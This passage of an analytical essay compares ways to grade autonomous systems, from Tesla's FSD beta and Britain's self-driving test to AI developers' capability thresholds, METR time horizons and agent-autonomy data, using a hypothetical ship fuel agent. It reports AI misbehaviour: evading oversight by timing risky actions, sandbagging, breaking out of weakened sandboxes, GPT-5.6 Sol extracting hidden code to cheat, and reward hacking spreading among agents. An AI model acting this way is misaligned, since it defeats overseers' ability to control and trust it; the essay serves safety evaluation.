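*Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021), the longer version of the argument, did refer to behaviour. It appealed to the "reality" of the beta's capabilities and cited customers' videos, many of which showed dangerous driving. However, it used the videos mainly to show that customers were operating the cars as if they were validating a Level 4 system, which is evidence about the purpose of the trips, not about how well the software drove.

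Grading by competence might even have helped Tesla. In one video, the beta turned unsafely into oncoming traffic. An examiner grading it on safe unaided driving would therefore have given it a low level, where California's rules were lightest. As a result, the prototypes that most needed supervision would have received the least. The same mistake is possible on the ship, since a fuel agent that often proposes dangerous transfers has no less authority over the valves than one that proposes good ones.

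The case is therefore clearer evidence against grading by self-declared intent than for grading by behaviour. Koopman returned to the problem in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, which describes the difference between Level 2 and Level 4 as essentially "in the mind of the manufacturer". A car that crosses the United States without intervention is still Level 2 if its maker intends a person to supervise it. But one such trip would be poor evidence that the car needs no supervision, which would take far more driving to show.

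Koopman's remedy doesn't rely on measured performance either. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) proposed separating finished products that resemble cruise control from test platforms, and holding the test platforms to a standard for safe road testing. Koopman later suggested treating a car as autonomous, whatever level the manufacturer claims, if a remote connection can control its motion or if it is a robotaxi with no driver and no driver's controls inside. These later criteria still rely on design, but inspectors can check for a remote connection or a missing steering wheel, and a company can't change either by redescribing its intentions.

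Behaviour would be more useful for checking whether the person does the job the level assigns. A driver in California told the authorities he had fallen asleep with his Tesla in self-driving mode before it hit a patrol car (KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*). Nobody was supervising the car, but under J3016 the feature was still Level 2.

### The British test

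British law asks about intention and ability together. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle satisfies the "self-driving test" if it meets two conditions:

- It is "designed or adapted with the intention" that one of its features will let it travel autonomously.
- It is "capable of doing so, by means of that feature, safely and legally".

A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". It travels safely if it drives to an acceptably safe standard, and legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Whether a vehicle passes can depend on place and circumstances, so a car might pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets at night.

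The Secretary of State for Transport, not the manufacturer, decides whether a vehicle passes, guided by a published statement of safety principles. These principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The test continues to apply after authorisation, and the minister can suspend or vary an authorisation. Much of the evidence comes from the companies, so the Act makes it a crime to withhold or misrepresent information that affects safety.

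The FSD beta of 2021 would have failed this test because it needed a driver to watch the road, and that driver would have remained legally responsible. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle as self-driving, or in a way that could persuade drivers that they needn't pay attention. A British manufacturer that denies its car is meant to drive itself therefore can't advertise it as self-driving. In California, Tesla used the Level 2 label to avoid the testing rules while its advertising promised much more than Level 2.

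Britain is cautious in requiring both conditions, because once a car passes the test, the person in it is allowed to stop supervising it. The same requirement would be a poor rule for deciding who must do extra safety work. If California applied its testing rules only to cars that were both intended to drive themselves and able to do so safely, the rules would not cover unsafe prototypes. Either condition alone should be enough to require extra safety work. A fuel agent could then get a stricter grade because its supplier meant it to work without close checking, or because the ship's records showed that the officer had stopped checking.

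Nobody has yet applied the British test to a real case. Section 1 was not in force when the Act became law in May 2024, and the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves the first version of the safety principles and they take effect. The principles were still a draft in September 2026, when ITS UK, a transport technology association, published its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft covers matters such as obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK supported it as a sensible foundation.

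## Do AI developers' capability thresholds grade agents by behaviour?

The companies that build the most capable AI models grade them partly by observation. They test how well a model performs dangerous tasks and strengthen their safeguards if its ability reaches a set level, called a capability threshold. Most thresholds concern what a model can do when someone gives it a task and equips it properly. How the model behaves when left to itself usually matters later, when the company decides whether the safeguards are good enough. A few thresholds also depend on how people use the model, and these come closest to an autonomy grade.

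### From a threat to a safeguard

Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, analysts start with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could lead to severe harm. They identify the main foreseeable paths to that harm and the minimum abilities a model would need to follow them. Google calls that minimum a "critical capability level". A model reaches the cyberattack level, for example, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Other critical levels cover weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, added "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

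Google then uses "early warning evaluations" to find out how close a model is to a level. Testers try to give the model suitable software tools and computing time, so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build with it. Google normally does this before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version's new abilities are enough to undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Under such a rule, a retrained fuel agent could need new tests even if every interface on the ship stayed the same.

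A model that reaches a critical level needs stronger safeguards. Security measures protect its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft and tampering. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and checking who its users are. Google assesses the remaining risk and supports the assessment with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the model's general release.

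### Alert levels and safety buffers

Models improve between assessments, so a company that waited for a model to reach a critical level might find out too late. Google therefore sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, to flag a model that could reach that level before the next assessment. Suppose the fuel agent's supplier retrains it every month but tests it only in January and July. The alert threshold would have to be low enough that an agent that tested below it could not pass the critical level during the five untested versions between tests.

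After an alert, Google examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves applying safeguards. If Google judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets a company respond to an alert by changing the threshold that triggered it. Google gives no figure for the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level.

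The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold safety buffer, measured in "effective compute", which combines computing power and the efficiency of training methods. Anthropic (2026) has acknowledged that it did not explicitly design its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise one. An assessor who wanted to add a numerical safety margin to a behavioural grade would need a better basis than Anthropic had.

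### Google's level for stealth

One of Google's tracked levels covers "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches this level when it can find and use relevant details of its deployment setting and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

This level matters for the control category because an analyst who gives the fuel agent a 3 is relying on the officer to catch bad proposals. An agent with these abilities might work out that the officer stops reading towards the end of a watch, and hold back a risky transfer until then. The analyst would then need evidence that the officer could catch an agent that was trying to get bad proposals past them, which is harder than catching honest mistakes.

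Reaching the level has fairly mild consequences. Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside the company, such as automating AI research. If it finds the internal risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. It can also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. A model therefore reaches this level because of its abilities, but evidence about its behaviour can then justify using it without much extra protection.

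### The argument from inability

Google treats the risk from a model as acceptable if the model is below all of Google's capability thresholds, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had until then been confident in releasing models because of their "own limitations".

The reasoning is attractive because if a model can't do something essential to an attack, nobody has to predict whether it would try to, or whether its safeguards would hold against a determined user. But the argument depends on a complete list of the paths to harm and on tests that reveal everything the model can do, and tests may miss some capabilities.

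Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold also gets harder as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. That August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

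For the fuel agent, the argument from inability would cover only part of the danger. Developing a biological weapon takes skill, so a model's lack of skill is a protection. But a fatal fuel fire can start with a misread tank, and a less capable agent may misread tanks more often. Tests might show that the agent can't deceive the officer or plan a way around the pressure trip, but they couldn't show that it can't propose a dangerous command, because proposing commands is its job. Probably the most important difference between the two kinds of grading is that capability thresholds deal with harms that take ability to cause, while an autonomy grade also has to cover harm caused by incompetence.

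### What the frameworks grade

The table shows what each framework grades and what follows from the grade. It covers the three companies' policies and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework | What puts a model at a level | How conduct comes in | What the level triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Ability; for one AI research level, acceleration that has already happened | Propensities and past incidents affect the assessment of remaining risk | Security and deployment safeguards, with a safety case at critical levels |
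| Anthropic | Ability; for misalignment, ability together with reliance and access | Propensities are evidence in its risk reports | Safeguards or published risk analysis, and a "strong argument" recommended for the whole industry |
| OpenAI | Ability; for self-improvement, also the effect on the pace of research | Some propensities add to what the case for the safeguards must cover | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development at the Critical level |
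| EU Code | Mainly ability, in tiers that each developer defines | Developers may include propensities in the tiers | A decision about whether the risk is acceptable |

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, most resembles an autonomy grade. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The same model could meet this threshold in one job and not in another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies, where a model might influence its successors' training or the evidence about their safety.

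These conditions would also work well for the fuel agent, on a smaller scale. Reliance is how far the officer depends on the agent's proposals, access is which systems the agent can reach, and ability is whether it could get a bad command past the safeguards. Reliance and access can change even if the model doesn't. Reliance would increase if the ship cut its crew, and access would increase if a technician left the agent connected to the maintenance console.

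Some thresholds for AI research depend on results. A model reaches Google's first research level only if it "has been used" to accelerate AI development, making progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Google may judge this partly from its own rate of progress. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own experience is a good guide to what the model can achieve in that field. Google has to test more cautiously for misuse, because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk. Google's next research level depends on ability instead. A model reaches it if it could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams at roughly comparable cost.

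Grading by results has a drawback, because the grade comes only after the agent has acted. A similar rule on the ship would move the fuel agent to a stricter category only after it had already run the valves unsupervised. OpenAI addresses this by accepting either of two indicators for its Critical level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is a superhuman research agent. The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

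OpenAI also names propensities in some of its "research categories", which cover risks it does not yet track with thresholds. One category is sandbagging, the ability and propensity to perform differently in safety tests than in real conditions. Another is the ability and propensity to undermine safeguards. If OpenAI finds this in a model that has reached High or Critical in a tracked category, the model's level does not change, but the case for the model's safeguards must hold up despite the finding.

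Astra was the first model to get a Critical rating. OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development at that level until the company had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI stopped some of the work while the rating was still provisional. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a continuing hold on its largest planned run. The company cited the evidence about Astra's abilities and a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An event outside the threshold tests therefore helped change the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model with stronger protections on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out that level.

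OpenAI has said it will revise the Preparedness Framework, but version 2 still appears to be current. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises safeguards by stage, with containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. The stages differ in who can use the model and what it can reach, so affordances influence the safeguards even though they don't set the rating.

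Under Europe's Code, as published in July 2025, each developer defines its own risk tiers and its own criteria for accepting the risk, so the companies are not on a common scale. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly summarises the company's approach under the Code, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. Models from two companies may have met quite different definitions of the first cyber level, whereas two fuel agents with a control category of 3 have at least met the same written definition.

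### Where the comparison with autonomy grades fails

OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, whereas MIL-STD-882E counts a single death as catastrophic. The fuel agent could therefore have a criticality index of 1 without coming near any of OpenAI's thresholds.

The grades also lead to different work. A software criticality index determines how deeply a project must analyse and test the software, while a capability threshold mostly determines what protections to put around the model. The two overlap somewhat, since Google requires a safety case at critical levels, and a safety case needs evidence. But a company could follow its policy closely and still have no rule for how much evidence is enough. The 2025 blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the sections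 on safeguards generally omit any "level of assurance" and so amount to a weak commitment. MIL-STD-882E does specify how much is enough through its levels of rigor, although code analysis reveals little about a learned agent.

A threshold normally applies to a model, while a control category applies to one function in a system. When one model performs several functions, giving it a single grade means nobody can overlook the connection between them. The fuel agent, for example, writes both the valve commands and the tank summary that the officer checks them against. But a single grade cannot distinguish valve commands from the daily log, so it doesn't help decide which function needs more testing. Google acknowledges a related limit at its first research level, where it expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into workflows, not from a model alone.

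Competitors' releases can also affect what a threshold requires. Google may accept weaker protections if equally capable models with few safeguards are already public, because its own release would then add little risk. This makes some sense for misuse, since an attacker could use another model, but not for the ship, where a careless fuel agent on another vessel does not reduce the danger on this one.

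### Why Anthropic moved away from fixed levels

Anthropic's policy used to be more like MIL-STD-882E. It required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, when a model reached a given capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3, in February 2026, stopped using the levels to define what future models would need but kept the name for existing safeguards.

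Appendix B of the current version explains that Anthropic found specific lists of controls for future abilities "overly rigid", and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue and which threats the argument should cover. At the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. At the higher threshold, the argument also has to cover well-resourced groups. Anthropic also wrote that it could not yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

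The change had begun in 2024, when Anthropic replaced pre-specified tests with a general requirement to show that a model was far enough from each threshold. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next level ahead of time, because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". OpenAI is moving in a similar direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

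Anthropic also had a commercial and strategic reason, arguing that if one developer paused alone, it would fall behind less careful rivals, which could make the world less safe. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do, and most of the strong arguments are in the second group. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, predicted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the move away from "hard commitments" would upset some people.

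Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction was rather negative. They thought that dropping the implied promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports, and independent review is required only in narrow circumstances.

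Williams and Freund's view improved as they looked more closely. They valued the new risk reports, which cover some internal models and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. They noted that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, had never clearly defined the higher levels it was giving up, and had always had an escape clause in case competitors did less. On balance, they thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to make a promise it would not keep.

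The critics' case is stronger on the research threshold, a fixed line that Anthropic removed at about the time it was finding it hard to show that its models were below it. The old policy required an "affirmative case" that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic described the difficulty of ruling out that a model had reached this threshold. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed it and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic was still assessing the risk, as it had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports instead of relying on the threshold alone.

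### Lessons for other grading schemes

Some of Anthropic's reasons do not apply to the ship. A navy that buys fuel systems can demand the same grades from every supplier, so a careful supplier need not lose out to a careless one. Engineers also know much more about stopping fuel than anyone knows about containing future AI models, so they can decide in advance that an agent with more control needs a second pressure trip. They would have more trouble choosing all the agent's tests in advance. Anthropic's approach seems better for that part, and the grade could state what the project must show while leaving it some freedom in how to show it.

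That freedom means someone competent has to judge each argument. Anthropic conceded that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and recommended that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. A fixed table is cruder, but a purchaser without much expertise can check whether a supplier has followed it.

Defining a threshold by results is also difficult. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was whether the threshold would be met if AI tools greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress steady. Anthropic decided that it would not. A similar problem arises on the ship if the agent proposes more dangerous commands but a new officer catches more of them. The agent would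 have become more dangerous, but the number of accidents might not change. Whoever writes the grade has to decide beforehand whether it describes the agent alone or the whole arrangement it works in.

Grading agents raises the same incentive problem. Williams and Freund explained that one of Anthropic's justifications for version 3 of its policy was that the old version gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could mean costly safeguards or a pause. A fuel agent's supplier already has a reason to claim category 3. If the grade came from tests that the supplier designed and ran, the supplier would have more ways to get the result it wanted.

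OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests a partial remedy. The company began to add safeguards when it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. A similar rule on the ship would keep the agent in category 2 until its supplier had made the case for category 3. If evidence were lacking, the supplier would have to do more analysis, and the crew would not be exposed to more risk in the meantime. Someone independent of the supplier would still have to judge the case.

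## Should a grade rest on what an agent can do, is left to do, or tends to do?

A supplier who wants category 3 for the fuel agent could point to several kinds of behaviour. Tests might measure the agent's capability by showing how complicated a fuel transfer it can plan. The ship's logs might show how much it does before anyone steps in. This measures how much autonomy people actually allow it, which is a large part of its effective authority. Trials might measure its propensity by showing how often it skips a tank check when doing so would save time.

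Researchers have used "autonomy" to mean more than one of these. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) defined it in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* by how well an agent performs as tasks become more complex, which makes it a kind of ability. Cihon and colleagues scored it from code without running the agent. A buyer told only that an agent has "low autonomy" therefore can't tell whether the agent is weak or its users watch it closely.

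### What the agent can do

The best-known measure of ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to do it.

METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The tasks mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The model makes six attempts at each task, and METR's reviewers look for attempts in which it cheated. They then fit a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to this formula:

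chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the model's horizon (the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success), and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

The horizon measures difficulty, although its name suggests the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

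Horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

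The individual values are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. This is a bigger problem for grading than for forecasting the trend, because an assessor has to decide whether a model's horizon is above or below a line.

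The time-horizon scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours. If each tenfold increase raised the grade by one level, some levels would require much more improvement than others.

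A 50% success rate would be alarming if the task were getting around the pressure trip, but it would make the fuel agent useless for routine transfers. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because that would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The 50% time horizon is therefore better suited to detecting a dangerous ability than to showing that an agent is dependable.

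It may also not apply to ships. Wang and colleagues sorted the examples in 43 agent benchmarks by occupation and found that only 0.7% concerned architecture and engineering, although about 71% of the work in that field is digital. Even in AI research, where METR's tasks fit best, models appear to do much worse on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 and 9 minutes. Extrapolations can be wrong, but a gap this large is a good reason for the supplier to test the fuel agent on fuel transfers instead of quoting a general score.

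### What people leave it to do

An agent's users decide how much of its ability it gets to use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is probably the most detailed public study of those decisions. It draws on sessions in Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software, and on 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls from the interface through which customers build Claude into their own products. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could not link the tool calls from the customer interface into sessions.

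| Measure | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Typical time Claude works before stopping | Claude Code | About 45 seconds (median) |
| Time in the longest 0.1% of turns | Claude Code | From under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | Claude Code | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
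| Turns that the user interrupts | Claude Code | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones |
| Actions with some human involvement | Customers' products | 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |
| Actions with at least one apparent safeguard | Customers' products | 80% |
| Actions that appear irreversible | Customers' products | 0.8% |

Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, so an analyst who graded its autonomy from those settings would count the user as a control entity. By their 750th session, users had turned that control off in more than 40% of sessions. A careful analyst would notice that the product allows this, but only usage data could show how common it is.

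The autonomy that agents exercised in practice also changed somewhat independently of their ability. The longest turns lengthened smoothly, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model, so the company thinks growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. It also concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. The evidence for this is suggestive, but turn length is a poor measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing rapidly.

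Anthropic interpreted the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users were still supervising Claude, but now by letting it proceed and stepping in when something needed correcting. The company therefore argued against rules requiring a person to approve every action, which it said could cause friction without making anyone safer.

That may be right for software, where people can test the result and usually undo it. It is less convincing for a fuel valve. The interruption rate is also weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). An officer on the ship might interrupt just as often for similar reasons and still miss the one proposal that could start a fire.

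Anthropic also had Claude score groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories averaged 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy. These scores are useful for comparing actions, but Anthropic did not treat them as precise measurements. Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Claude also sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true rates of oversight are probably lower than those in the table.

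This would be easier on a ship, because it has one agent and a few officers, and its log could include how long the officer spent on each proposal.

### What it tends to do

To measure propensity, testers write scenarios that give the agent an ordinary job and leave an unsafe shortcut open, without asking the agent to take it. They decide beforehand what counts as taking the shortcut, run the agent, and have people or another model check the transcripts. To measure ability, they would instead tell the agent to find a way around a safeguard, such as a pressure trip, and give it as much help as they could.

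The rate can be the share of runs in which the agent takes the shortcut or the share of scenarios in which it does so at least once, and these may differ greatly. An agent that took the shortcut in one of ten runs of every scenario would have a rate of 10% by runs and 100% by scenarios.

Anthropic measured one such rate by weakening a sandbox on purpose and counting the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the results:

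| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is too small to justify different grades. The two versions of Mythos differ by a factor of more than twelve, so a grade based on the older version's conduct would be badly out of date for the newer one. However, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

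These percentages do not show how often misconduct occurs in ordinary work, because the testers chose situations in which it was possible and worth examining. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. That test counted different acts in a different setting, so its figure does not conflict with the earlier one, but neither figure is Mythos 5's overall propensity for misconduct.

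To estimate a rate in service, an assessor has to multiply the rate in each situation by how often that situation occurs, then add the results. Suppose the fuel agent skips a tank check on 20% of its proposals when the ship is behind schedule and on 0.1% otherwise. A scenario set split evenly between the two situations gives a rate of about 10%. If the ship is behind schedule one day in fifty, the rate over a year is about 0.5%, or an average of one skipped check a day. That average is also misleading, because most of the skipped checks happen on the days when the ship is behind schedule, at about 40 a day.

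### The case for grading on ability alone

Most developers' capability thresholds give priority to ability, and there are good reasons for an autonomy grade to do the same. An agent's ability does not depend on whether the ship is late. If the fuel agent cannot work out how to get a dangerous command past the pressure trip, no deadline or bad example will make it do so deliberately. An agent's ability therefore limits how much harm it could do through deliberate misconduct.

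METR (2026) made a similar choice when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It focused on ability because it considered ability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, though it expected conduct to matter more as models improve. It also had a reason to distrust good conduct. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Sol's misbehaviour, by contrast, was fairly overt, which reassured METR that OpenAI would notice something worse.

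But METR's evaluation also shows that testers cannot always measure ability separately from conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its time horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
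|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the post, but METR reported that the review did not change its conclusions. A grade based on ability alone would have depended on how the assessor chose to treat cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work a model can do, but it could be a mistake in a safety grade, because finding and using a forbidden route is one of the abilities an assessor should worry about.

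The other objection is that ability no longer distinguishes the candidate agents. If models can finish tasks that take a person a week, almost any strong model could probably plan a harmful sequence of valve commands, given suitable tools and instructions. A grade based on that ability would put nearly all of them in the strictest category. That would be cautious, but it would not help a buyer choose between an agent that broke out of a weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios and one that did so in 3.1%. Suppliers would also get no credit for making an agent better behaved.

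Counting propensity would restore the distinction, but a rate of dangerous proposals is more like a failure rate than the degree of control that MIL-STD-882E grades. Of the three measures, autonomy in use best matches what the control category is supposed to describe. Ability helps an assessor judge whether the safeguards would stop a determined agent, and propensity helps estimate how often they would need to.

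What an agent tends to do matters most to the grade itself when it concerns the limits on the agent. If an agent often gets around its permissions, those permissions do not confine it, which is a good reason for a stricter grade. A low rate of getting around them is weaker evidence for a lenient grade, because the rate may rise if conditions change.

### Other agents can change the rate

An agent that behaves well alone may behave badly among other agents. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, studied reward hacking, or getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on about 20,000 agents built from six frontier models.

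Some of these agents rarely cheated when they worked alone. After they saw a teammate cheat and get away with it, 94% of them cheated. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to keep the others from cheating, which suggests that they were copying a method and not just responding to a reward. They also went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

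The 94% shows how much a rate can change while the model stays the same, though it doesn't predict what would happen on ships, and cheating on a test task is much less serious than causing a fire. The fuel agent's supplier could test it alone and honestly report that it almost never skips a tank check. If the agent later shared a log with a cargo agent that recorded checks nobody had made, the supplier's figure might no longer apply.

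*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on software and consulting tasks. The teams behaved less safely, and the paper traced much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

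These results weaken the case for counting a second agent, added to review the fuel agent's proposals, as one of the several independent protections that category 3 requires. If each agent leaves the checking to the other, the pair could be less safe than the fuel agent alone. The project would have to test the two together, with the same division of duties they will have on the ship. If someone later removed the safety lead to save money, the test result would no longer hold, even though neither model had changed.

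### Training can improve the score without improving the agent

Suppliers will try to lower a propensity figure once a grade depends on it, and some methods are better than others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits.

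Other training had broader effects. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is different from acting. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

Some propensities are stable enough to carry over to unfamiliar situations, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to grade them. But an assessor cannot tell from a test score alone whether an agent has improved generally or only in the tested scenarios. If the supplier had trained the fuel agent on the assessor's scenarios, the agent might check the tank every time in those scenarios but skip the check in a slightly different transfer. To detect this, the assessor would need a second set of scenarios that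 the supplier had never seen.

METR believes that the instructions in its testing software and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Two laboratories could therefore get different cheating rates for the same fuel agent if only one told it to finish "as quickly as possible."

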